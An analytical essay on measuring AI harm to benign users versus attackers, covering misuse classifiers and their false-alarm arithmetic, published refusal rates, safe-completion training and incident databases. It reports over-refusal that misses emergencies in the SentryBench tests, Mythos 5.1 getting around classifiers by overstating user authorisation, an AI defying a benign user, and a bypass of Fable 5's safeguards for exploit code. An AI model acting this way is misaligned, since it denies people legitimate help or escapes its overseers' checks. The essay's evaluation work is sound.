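| Goal | Steal patient records and demand a ransom | Population | Adults who ask about their medicines |
| Skill | Can program, but has never broken into a network | Vulnerability | Some are frail and take several drugs |
| Access | An ordinary paid account | Setting | A phone app, with no doctor present |
| Budget | Two weeks and $500 | Length of use | Daily, for months |
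| Target | A small hospital | Trust in the answer | Most act on it without checking |

To account for the attacker's skill, evaluators need an uplift trial with people of similar skill. To account for the budget, they need a search that records the cost of each successful attack, like FAR.AI's. The attacker's access determines which version of the product to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The company tests Mythos 5.1 to learn what the model can do, and Fable 5.1 to learn what the public can get from it. The attacker's goal and target determine the task. Someone who wants a hospital's records must succeed at a series of steps, so a simulated break-in is a better test than a set of single questions.

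For benign users, evaluators need a random sample of real conversations to represent the population, and graders who know something about the person asking to account for vulnerability. To test the effect of length of use, they need long simulated conversations, since a chatbot may answer well at first but badly by its fiftieth reply. To account for the setting, they need to test the finished product. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own chat service, the safety instructions there improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so a test of the model without those instructions would have given a different result. Trust is the hardest condition to test, because a company would have to ask users later whether they had checked the answer or acted on it.

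Measures of severity depend on the threat model too. Anthropic has drafted a scale that scores cybersecurity jailbreaks on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. If the first score is zero, so is the overall rating. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw that affected widely used software and became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it led a model to find the flaw when no other tool could, but it would rate zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

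Dangerous medical advice would also rate zero on this scale, since it gives nobody a new way to attack a computer. A scale for harm to benign users would have to score how many people receive the output, how likely they are to notice the mistake, and whether anyone can undo the damage.

### Matching safeguards to each

| Safeguard | Effect on benign-user harm | Effect on extracted harm |
|---|---|---|
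| Better default answers | Prevents mistakes before anyone acts on them | Little |
| Crisis support | Helps people who show signs of distress | Little |
| Age protections | Reduce harm to children | Little |
| Confirmation before irreversible actions | Lets users catch an agent's mistakes | Can stop an outsider's hidden instructions, but not a malicious user |
| Misuse classifiers | Little, and they block some legitimate work | Stop many attempts |
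| Account enforcement | Little, and some bans are mistaken | Limits retries |
| Vetted access | Little, but it gives professionals back some blocked help | Keeps the strongest capabilities from most attackers |
| Monitoring | Can find common failures, at some cost to privacy | Finds attacks that spread over many requests |
| Tighter permissions for agents | Limit the damage from mistakes | Limit the damage from hidden instructions |
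| Training that penalises harmful detail | Makes some unsafe answers milder | Makes some unsafe answers less useful |

Several of these safeguards have to detect something, and how sensitive they can be depends largely on how much harm a false alarm does. If a chatbot offers a crisis line to someone who was only quoting a song, the user loses a few seconds, so a company can set a low threshold. A mistaken ban can stop somebody from working, so banning a user requires much stronger evidence.

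Confirmation requests have a similar drawback. If one task in 10,000 contains a hazard and the agent asks permission before every task, users will approve 9,999 harmless requests for each dangerous one, and most users will stop reading the requests. An agent that asks only before deleting files, spending money or writing to outsiders will interrupt less often. Confirmation requests can also stop an attack through hidden instructions if the user notices that they never asked for the action, but they won't stop a malicious user, who will approve it.

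Monitoring can serve both groups, but it reduces benign users' privacy. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that all traffic, including business customers' traffic, be stored for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that no single request would reveal. Anthropic said it would also use the data to find and reduce false alarms. Its *Made with Fable 5.1*, published that September, announced a system that lets business customers keep the data on cloud infrastructure they control. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use the model with no data retention.

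### The arithmetic of screening

A misuse classifier has to find a few attackers among a very large number of benign users. If 1,000 of 100 million conversations are attacks, a filter that catches 95% of the attacks and flags 0.1% of the benign conversations will flag 950 attacks and about 100,000 benign conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
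| Innocent conversations | 99,999 | 99,899,001 | 99,999,000 |
| Total | 100,949 | 99,899,051 | 100,000,000 |

The filter sorts 99.9% of conversations correctly, yet only 0.94% of its flags are right. The reason is easiest to see with odds:

Odds that a flag is right = odds that a conversation is an attack × (catch rate / false-alarm rate)

A flag multiplies the odds of an attack by 950, from one in 100,000 to about one in 105. Catching every attack would raise the share of correct flags only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 105,000.

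Whether such a filter is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the company banned every flagged user, about 99 in 100 of those banned would be innocent. Spending five minutes on each flag would take its staff about 8,400 hours, or roughly a year's work for four people. Anthropic chose a milder response for Fable 5, in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged request and the user receives a notice. A wrongly flagged user is then affected only by the difference between the two models' answers.

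Stopping an attack also doesn't always prevent harm. Suppose all 950 attacks would have succeeded, one in 100 would have led to a harmful event, and a quarter of those events would have been due to the AI. The filter would then prevent about 2.4 events and interrupt about 42,000 innocent conversations for each event prevented. If an interruption costs a user $1, the filter is worth having only against harms of more than about $42,000 each. By that standard, a filter could easily be worth having for weapons but not for $50 scams.

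### Published rates of false alarms

Anthropic has published several rates, but they count different things.

| System | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons classifiers, 2025 | 0.38% | Refusals on real traffic |
| Later version of the same design | 0.073% | Refusals on real traffic |
| New weapons classifiers, January 2026 | 0.05% | Refusals on real traffic |
| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Under 5% | Sessions in which any safeguard triggers |
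| Fable 5, August 2026 | About 85% fewer | Switches to another model on biology |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code |

The first three rows cover filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Anthropic tested the original filters, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded without them and 4.4% with them, so the invented catch rate of 95% is realistic for known kinds of attack. The refusal rates count refused attacks as well as false alarms, but attacks should be rare enough to make little difference.

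*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the new filters with the old design's published figure of 0.38%. This overstates the improvement, because the team's own later version of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic. A developer can also reduce any filter's false alarms by making it less sensitive, so a refusal rate needs to come with a measure of missed attacks.

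For that measure, the researchers hired people to look for attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The testers found 13 such attacks on the old design in 695,000 queries and one on the new design in 198,000. The new rate is about a quarter of the old one, but one successful attack is too few to show that the new design is better. At 95% confidence, its true rate could be as high as 0.028 per thousand queries, which is above the 0.019 measured for the old design.

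An average also doesn't show which users the filter interrupts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original filters flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test and 26% of those from an expert-level one, though larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes. A chemist could therefore find a filter almost unusable even if it flagged fewer than one in 200 conversations overall.

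The same problem affects the 5% figure for Fable 5, which is a limit on the average share of sessions with any trigger, right or wrong. A session may contain dozens of requests. SecurityBrief quotes a critic who mistakes the figure for a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, but says that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards far more often in testing. Both the limit and the higher rate for security prompts could be true. If 2% of sessions involve security work and half of those trigger a safeguard, they add only one percentage point to the average.

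Many of these false alarms were deliberate. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still obtains nothing dangerous. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass gave an attacker almost no uplift. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the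 technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more ordinary coding. An attack that would have added almost nothing to extracted harm therefore left benign users noticeably worse off.

### Narrower topics, second stages and vetted users

Blocking a narrower range of topics can reduce false alarms. Fable 5 originally sent almost all biology questions to another model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow everyday questions about health and education, such as how to interpret a lab result, while still blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design.

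Suppose two million of the 100 million conversations concern biology, and all 1,000 attacks are among them. Blocking the whole subject stops every attack, but only one in 2,000 blocked conversations is an attack. If narrower rules block 85% fewer conversations and still catch 980 attacks, about one in 306 is an attack. Whether it is acceptable to let the other 20 attacks through depends on their severity. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it hasn't published how many more attacks the change lets through.

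The 60% reduction for cybersecurity comes partly from a policy change. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 often refused to do, so some requests that used to trigger a safeguard are no longer violations. A company can lower its false-alarm rate this way without making its classifier more accurate.

A second classifier that checks only the flagged conversations can help much more. Suppose it confirms 95% of the real attacks and 1% of the false alarms. About 900 attacks and 1,000 innocent conversations remain from the original 100,949 flags, so 47% of the final flags are correct. The second classifier also misses about 48 attacks that the first one caught. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives the general rule that the two classifiers' ratios of catch rate to false-alarm rate multiply, which here gives 950 × 95.

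The rule holds only if the classifiers make independent mistakes. If the second repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 50,000 innocent conversations would still be flagged, and fewer than 2% of the flags would be right. *Agentic Security* warns that such overlap is likely when both stages use the same underlying model with different prompts, and that the second stage then adds latency without acting as a separate detector.

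Cunningham and colleagues' system avoids some of this overlap. Its first stage reads the protected model's own internal activations, which takes almost no extra compute, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, which were less correlated on jailbreak attempts than the scores of two separate classifiers. Out of 100 million conversations, the second stage would check about 5.5 million and the system would refuse about 50,000.

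Anthropic says that whether a task such as testing a network's resistance to break-ins is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. A classifier seldom has that information, but vetting users before giving them access provides it. Anthropic offers security professionals three levels of access with fewer blocks, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers and partners.

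If half of the 99,999 false alarms came from professionals who could pass such a check, exempting them would remove about 50,000. The exemption would also cover anyone who stole a professional's account. Vetting also excludes many honest people at first. For example, when Mythos 5.1 launched, Anthropic offered it only to a set of US organisations.

Invisible safeguards are another way to reduce false positives. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because attackers can probe it, while an invisible one can cover a narrower target with very few false positives. The company had used invisible safeguards for some requests to Fable 5, but it apologised and made them visible within days of the launch. The few benign users an invisible safeguard affects cannot tell that they have received a worse answer, so they have no reason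 to complain or look elsewhere.

### Penalising the answer instead of guessing the intent

Besides using classifiers alongside a model, developers train the model itself, traditionally to decide whether a request is acceptable and then either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works badly when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused a blunter question asking for the same information.

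The researchers, all at OpenAI, developed a method called safe-completion training and used it for GPT-5. In its first stage, the model learns from examples to answer fully, to give only general guidance, or to refuse and suggest an alternative. In the second stage, the model receives a reward for each answer:

r = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both scored from 0 to 1. A serious violation sets s to 0, which cancels the whole reward, while a minor one only reduces it. An answer can also earn helpfulness indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative.

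Suppose the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety. A full answer to a risky question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, so its reward is 0.18. A general answer without the dangerous details scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.6. A bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1. Training therefore favours the general answer, whoever is asking. Intent still matters in one case, because OpenAI's policy tells the model to refuse when a user clearly states a plan to cause harm.

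Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. They compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3.

| Apparent intent | Safety, experimental models | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 | Helpfulness of safe answers, experimental models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Higher | Slightly higher |
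| Dual-use | Higher | 9 percentage points higher | Slightly higher |
| Malicious | Similar | 10 percentage points higher | More than 1 point higher on a 4-point scale |

The experimental models are better evidence for the method than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, which differed in many other ways. The experimental models' large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts may partly reflect more informative refusals, because the scale gave a bare refusal 1 point and a reply with safety information 2. Some of the prompts labeled malicious probably came from benign users, though, because the grader tended to give ambiguous requests that label.

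The method also made failures milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled experiment, the new training slightly increased the number of unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity, but the researchers think the additional failures were mostly less severe. This result would look worse in a count of unsafe outputs, even if the expected harm had fallen.

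Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, reached similar conclusions. They judged 90% of the experimental models' answers safe with the new method and 87% with refusal training. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old model's in 30%, with ties in the rest.

This training can reduce both kinds of harm when the danger comes from the details of the answer, as with instructions for a weapon. It is less useful when the danger depends on the reader. For example, general advice about fasting could get a perfect safety score and still hurt someone with an eating disorder. The reward also scores each answer separately, so it can miss answers that are dangerous only when combined.

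### When blanket caution causes more harm

An unnecessary refusal could be fatal in an emergency service, though from a chatbot it is often only an annoyance. *SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) tested agents that could use simulated tools to dispatch responders, send public alerts and look up citizens' records. It used 190 scenarios built from real emergency calls, disaster messages and attack texts. In 40 scenarios the agent faced a genuine emergency with no attacker, and in 112 an attacker tried to make it ignore an emergency or take a harmful action. The rest were ambiguous reports that did not justify drastic action.

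The researchers compared agents without a defence, agents with a general instruction not to act when in doubt, and agents with a "trust gate". The gate sends an important action to a human for approval only if the incoming text matches a known pattern of manipulation. For each scenario, they added the cost of any missed emergency to the cost of any unwarranted action, then averaged the results:

H = (1/N) × Σ (cost of a missed emergency × u + cost of an unwarranted action × o)

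Here u is 1 if the agent failed to respond to an emergency, and o is 1 if it took a forbidden action. Each is 0 otherwise.

| Model and measure | No defence | Blanket caution | Trust gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, emergencies missed | 37.5% | 65% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, harm score | 0.85 | 1.33 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, emergencies missed | 44.4% | 100% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, harm score | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
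| GPT-5, emergencies missed | 62.5% | 100% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5, harm score | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.60 |

Blanket caution had the worst harm score for all three models. The "emergencies missed" rows cover only scenarios without an attacker. The trade-off is clearest for Haiku, the only model tested on all 190 scenarios. Its percentages correspond to 26 missed emergencies instead of 15, and two successful attacks instead of three. All the successful attacks worked by making the agent ignore a real emergency, so preventing one could not make up for missing 11 others.

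The results for Sonnet and GPT-5 are much less certain because these models faced only 45 scenarios, and the percentages imply about nine genuine emergencies each. Sonnet's attack success rate fell from 3.7% to zero, a difference of one attack out of 27.

The scoring may also exaggerate the harm from caution. The cautious agents had instructions to pass doubtful cases to a human, but the benchmark did not always count that as an acceptable response to an emergency. A quick human dispatcher might have saved some of the people it counted as missed. The researchers also chose the penalties themselves. Their attackers did not adapt to the defence, so caution might prevent more harm against more capable attackers. On the other hand, attacks made up 59% of the scenarios and would probably be a far smaller share of real calls, which would make blanket caution look even worse.

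Much of the over-refusal had little to do with danger. Without being told to be cautious, Haiku missed 18% of emergencies in call transcripts and 83% in terse disaster reports. GPT-5 ran on Microsoft's Azure service, whose own content filter blocked a real emergency as well as attacks. A test of the model alone would not have detected the filter's failure.

The trust gate did better because it leaves ordinary calls alone, but it depends on recognising the attack. One attack on Sonnet matched none of the gate's patterns and succeeded. A real emergency message that happened to match a pattern would have to wait for a human.

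### Whether misuse guardrails can cause misalignment

Strong safeguards may cause problems other than over-refusal. In November 2026, simeon_c argued in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* that they can also make an agent act against the interests of a benign user. The argument starts from an incident in which an AI system defied the writer's cofounder, who had no harmful purpose. To resist a persistent, skilled attacker, simeon_c reasons, a model has to become extremely suspicious of anything near a forbidden subject. That suspicion also affects harmless work on related subjects, where the model may resist its user or take drastic action.

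simeon_c would remove most cybersecurity safeguards, including filters that cut off an agent's work. For biology, the essay recommends keeping separate classifiers but removing the safeguards that training builds into the model. The essay offers no measurements and presents this as a best guess, to be tested by experiment.

Some evidence fits the argument. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. But security tasks often require an agent to get around barriers, so they could produce more misbehaviour even in a model without guardrails. Anthropic also found, through monitoring, that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored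 completions. These cases support the weaker claim that a block in the middle of a task can prompt an agent to misbehave. But the agents were trying to finish the user's task, while simeon_c is concerned about an agent that turns against the user.

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI found that new safety training made answers to dual-use prompts safer without making the model less helpful to benign users. This is modest evidence that the trade-off between safety and helpfulness is avoidable. However, they tested written answers rather than long tasks in which an agent could resist its user.

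Anthropic's overall misalignment score can't settle the question, because it counts cooperation with a malicious user as misaligned behaviour. If weaker guardrails made a model more willing to help attackers but less likely to defy benign users, the two changes could cancel out in the score. A useful test would score the two behaviours separately.

simeon_c proposes giving models prompts that range from closely related to cybersecurity to completely unrelated, and predicts that misbehaviour will rise steeply near the forbidden subject. On its own, that result wouldn't reveal whether the guardrails or the subject had caused the rise. The researchers would also need to run the same harmless tasks on models with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would be a good pair for testing the effect of outside filters, because the underlying model is identical. For the effect of training,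 researchers would need two models that differ only in their safety training, like OpenAI's experimental pair.

Another of simeon_c's proposals is to estimate what share of serious cyber incidents already involve closed commercial models, and to remove the models' built-in safeguards if the share is above half. That share would not support the decision, because it counts only the attacks that got through. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts with closed models, the safeguards stop 950, and the other 50 cause incidents. If attackers using other tools cause 30 more, closed models account for 62.5% of the 80 incidents, and the rule would mean removing safeguards that had stopped 95% of the attempts.

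## One combined figure or two separate ones

Choosing between two models can mean accepting more of one kind of harm to get less of the other. Suppose a service has 100 million benign conversations and 10,000 attacks a day, and the company must choose one of these models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Benign conversations that fail | 1 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
| Attacks that succeed | 20% | 2% |
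| Unsafe outputs to benign users per day | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Unsafe outputs to attackers per day | 2,000 | 200 |
| Total with equal weights | 3,000 | 5,200 |
| Total if an extracted output counts ten times as much | 21,000 | 7,000 |

Model A is safer by the first total and model B by the second. If w is the weight of an extracted output, the models tie when

1,000 + 2,000w = 5,000 + 200w

so w is 4,000 / 1,800, or about 2.2. Anyone who considers an extracted output more than 2.2 times as harmful as an unsafe output to a benign user should choose B.

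### What a single figure hides

The equal-weight total depends on the number of attacks, which companies know only roughly. With more than about 22,000 attacks a day, B would produce fewer unsafe outputs than A even with equal weights. A reader who has only the totals of 3,000 and 5,200 can't work out that threshold.

A combined total can also rise while both of a model's failure rates fall. Suppose A's failure rate for benign users falls to 0.8 in 100,000 and its failure rate against attacks falls to 15%, but the number of attacks doubles. The total rises from 3,000 to 3,800, which makes A look about a quarter worse.

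The total also doesn't show which fix would help. Most of A's failures come from attacks, so the company could add a misuse classifier. If the classifier stopped nine in ten of the attacks that now succeed, A would have 1,000 failures with benign users and 200 with attackers. A would then match B against attackers and do much better than B with benign users. The classifier would also block some legitimate requests, which neither total includes.

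### What the weight contains

The weight combines several estimates from the formulas for the two kinds of harm:

w = (chance that the attacker acts × severity × share due to the AI) / (chance that the benign user's output leads to harm × severity)

In the first invented example, one in 100 extracted outputs led to a harmful event, and a quarter of those events were due to the AI, while one in 50 outputs to benign users led to harm. If all the events are equally severe, the weight w is 0.0025 / 0.02, or one eighth. For w to be ten, the attackers' events would have to be 80 times as severe. A company that publishes only a weight of ten has made an assumption about each of these factors, and a reader who disagrees with one of them can't correct it.

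One weight for all extracted outputs is also too crude, because it would give a working procedure for a weapon the same weight as an insult that only the attacker reads. Separate weights for different kinds of content would be more accurate, though each would need its own evidence.

Some weights also reflect value judgements. A company might give extra weight to catastrophes, or to harm to outsiders because they never chose to use the product. Both choices are defensible, but the company should state them separately from its estimates of severity because they aren't measurements.

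Even with two separate figures, deciding which model is safer requires a weight unless one model is better on both. A company that releases model A because it thinks A is safer has in effect chosen a weight below 2.2, even if nobody wrote it down. But separate figures let readers apply their own weights.

### How system cards lay out the tests

Anthropic's recent system cards report results for ordinary, harmful and adversarial requests separately. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model rarely refused benign requests about sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In longer conversations it did about as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Averaging these results could have hidden the decline on single harmful requests.

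The June card for the previous models has a similar layout. In it, Anthropic reported very low rates of over-refusal and room for improvement in some areas of child safety.

A reader can't calculate either harm to benign users or harm extracted by attackers from this layout, though it resembles separate counts of the two. The tests with benign requests mostly measure how much help users lose. The tests with harmful requests cover attackers who ask directly, and the jailbreak tests cover those who use a technique. The tests on suicide and eating disorders come closest to measuring harm to benign users, but they leave out most everyday advice. All these tests use selected prompts, so a reader would also need to know how often people send such requests. OpenAI's forecasts for production traffic are closer to real rates of failure, but they combine benign users with attackers.

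Even within one kind of test, a percentage can make a large change look small. *Section 8*, a third party's summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of requests that violate Anthropic's policies, 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. Its share of harmful responses was therefore almost three times as high, at about 2.2% compared with 0.8%. For the same card, Anthropic added a category for illegal drugs and split suicide and eating disorders into separate evaluations. Such changes can alter the overall average, so comparing cards requires the results for each category.

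### How databases code intent

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue that MIT researchers maintain, collects 1,725 risks from 74 documents and codes each by who causes it, whether it is intentional and when it occurs. It classes a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. Each group makes up 35% of the risks, and most of the rest come from sources that were unclear about intent. This even split reflects what authors chose to write about. The repository has no data on likelihood or severity, so it can't show which kind of harm is more common.

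The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit collection of reports about harm that occurred or nearly occurred. Several groups have coded its entries by intent. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) found some malicious intent in 8 of the 92 incidents then in the database. An early scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described on the database's *CSETv0* page, covered 100 incidents. More recently, a language model has coded incidents using MIT's scheme. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 incidents in its tracker, and MIT's *incident overview* reports that about half were intentional.

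| Coding | Incidents | Intentional | Unintentional | Unclear or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review in 2021 | 92 | 8 (9%) | Most of the rest | No figure |
| CSET's early scheme | 100 | 4 (4%) | 72 (72%) | 24 (24%) |
| MIT's scheme, on the database's website | 988 | 416 (42%) | 560 (57%) | 12 (1%) |
| MIT's tracker | 1,600 | About half | No figure | No figure |

The rows differ both in the incidents they cover and in what "intentional" means. CSET's coders called an incident "deliberate or expected" if the AI system had behaved roughly as at least one of the people responsible for it expected. If outsiders tricked a company's chatbot into producing hate speech, the coders could therefore call it an accident, whereas the 2021 review counted such manipulation as malicious.

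MIT's definition is also broader than "attacker" because a company can intend a harmful result without anyone attacking its system. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives the example of online marketplaces accused of rigging their search results to favour their own products. The 42% in the table is therefore not an estimate of the share of harm extracted by attackers.

The intentional share also rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to MIT's *incident timeline*. In an older version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors and misuse accounted for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those from 2025. Of the 426 incidents in that category, 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Cheap tools for making fake videos and voices may well have increased the number of such crimes, but journalists may also have become more interested in them.

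### How press coverage skews the share

Journalists decide much of what enters the AI Incident Database. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that they tend to cover surprising or controversial incidents, and that almost all the reports are in English. Hoffmann expects the database to contain too many cases of misuse and too few of the less spectacular harms from working systems that do not suit their setting.

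Suppose 9,000 accidents and 1,000 deliberate harms occur in a year, and the press covers one in 100 of the accidents and one in ten of the deliberate harms. The database would receive 90 accidents and 100 deliberate harms, so deliberate harms would make up 53% of its entries but only 10% of the harms that occurred. If the press then covered one in five of the deliberate harms, their share of entries would rise to 69% even if the harms had not changed.

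Coding rules can push the share in the other direction. Hoffmann coded a random sample of 200 incidents and found that most arose unintentionally, with 89 involving errors, malfunctions or bias in the AI. But Hoffmann treats intent as a spectrum that includes negligence and recklessness, and classed borderline cases as unintentional unless evidence suggested otherwise. In 48 other cases, it was unclear whether someone had misused an ordinary model or used one built to cause harm. That uncertainty matters little for separate counts of harm, because somebody wanted the harmful result either way.

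The number of entries is also a poor guide to the amount of harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count combines how often people report incidents, how much people use AI, and how often use leads to harm. The paper tests this on conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage these.

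| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of entries rose sixfold, but the estimated number of harmful responses rose only about 1.7-fold, and their share of conversations fell by almost half. Only six of the 12 entries for 2025 described an individual case. The others were safety tests or broader reports, one of which covered OpenAI's estimate of how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

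The estimates of harmful responses are probably too high. Mengesha and colleagues took ChatGPT's failure rates from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations and applied them to every chatbot. And a failure to discourage suicidal thoughts doesn't always lead to an injury. Even so, a database with 12 entries can't measure how often ordinary users receive harmful responses.

The same method worked less well for attackers. The researchers could not classify the trend for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers don't identify themselves and failed attacks go unreported. This is a practical reason to keep the counts separate. A company can divide failures with benign users by the number of benign conversations, but often nobody knows the number of attacks, which the company would need to calculate either an attack rate or a combined rate.

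Companies' own disclosures don't provide the missing information. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and matched 1,901 of them to the responsible companies' US securities filings. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of these incidents. They had never disclosed the relevant type of risk for 33% of system failures and 42% of fraud, scam and manipulation incidents. The paper suggests that fraud is often missing because victims bear its cost and companies rarely do. Filings are written for investors, so they will tend to leave out harm that costs the company nothing, whoever intended it.

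### Malicious use and malfunctions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review for governments of the evidence on general-purpose AI, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers crime with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of human control. Systemic risks come from widespread use and include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

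Bengio and colleagues do not add the categories together, and they warn that a risk can belong to more than one. The manipulation section of their chapter on malicious use also discusses people who become dependent on AI without anyone intending it. The section on human autonomy, under systemic risks, covers companion apps and the small share of users who show signs of increasing loneliness. A reader who counted only "malfunctions" as harm to benign users would therefore miss some of that harm.

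The three categories organise evidence well because each groups risks with broadly similar mechanisms. They would work less well for counting harm, since a company that added up overlapping categories could count one injury twice. The researchers say that systematic data on the frequency and severity of crimes involving AI-generated content remains limited, so the report could not have offered a reliable total anyway.

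### Whether both kinds come from the same weakness

If ordinary failures and successful attacks have the same cause, counting them separately may seem artificial. This objection is based on two papers about image classifiers. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, questioned the popular study of tiny changes to images that make a classifier mislabel them. They found it unclear why these errors posed a different security problem from other errors. They adopted a definition under which any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake is adversarial. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match, for example, might evade a copyright filter by cropping the picture or filming a television screen.

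In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used theory and experiments to connect errors on adversarial images with errors on images containing random noise. They concluded that both come from the same phenomenon, so improving a classifier's resistance to one should go together with improving its resistance to the other.

In a simplified case, a flat boundary separates images a classifier labels correctly from those it gets wrong, and random noise with standard deviation σ changes each pixel value. If the noise pushes 1% of copies of an image across the boundary, the boundary is 2.33σ from the image. With 10,000 pixel values, the total change from noise has a length of about 100σ, but almost none of it is towards the boundary. An attacker who knows the right direction can cross the boundary with a change about one fortieth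 as large. Both the random errors and the attack are possible because the boundary is close to the image.

But an improvement can help more against random errors than against attacks, even when both exploit the same weakness. If better training cuts ordinary users' error rate from 1% to 0.1%, the boundary moves from 2.33σ to 3.09σ. An attacker who could make a change of 5σ in the right direction would still succeed every time.

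Language models may also have weaknesses that lead to both kinds of harm, since harmless rewording can greatly change the chance of an unsafe answer. The two failure rates can still differ widely, as they did for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the *OpenAgentSafety* tests. If a company records the cause of each failure alongside the user's intent, its engineers can fix a shared weakness without merging the counts.

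Gilmer and colleagues also give a reason to treat attackers separately. They ask researchers to specify what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and whether the attacker acts before or after the defender builds the model. An attacker who acts after can adapt to the model, unlike a benign user.

### Other objections to splitting

Separate counts let a company hide harm by calling harmed users misusers, which shrinks its benign-user count and perhaps supports its defence in court. If the company behind model A relabelled 500 of its 1,000 failures with benign users as attacks, its benign-user count would fall by half while its attacker count would rise by only a quarter.

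The relabelling would leave an equal-weight total at 3,000, which is an advantage of combining the counts, but it would change a weighted total. With a weight of ten, A's total would rise from 21,000 to 25,500, so the company would gain nothing from the relabelling. With a weight of one eighth, the total would fall from 1,250 to about 813.

It would protect the counts better to require the company to point to evidence in the conversation or the account before it labelled a user an attacker, and to let outside reviewers check a sample. Hoffmann's default for borderline cases follows the same principle. If the company also published its unweighted total, readers could see when a fall in one count matched a rise in the other.

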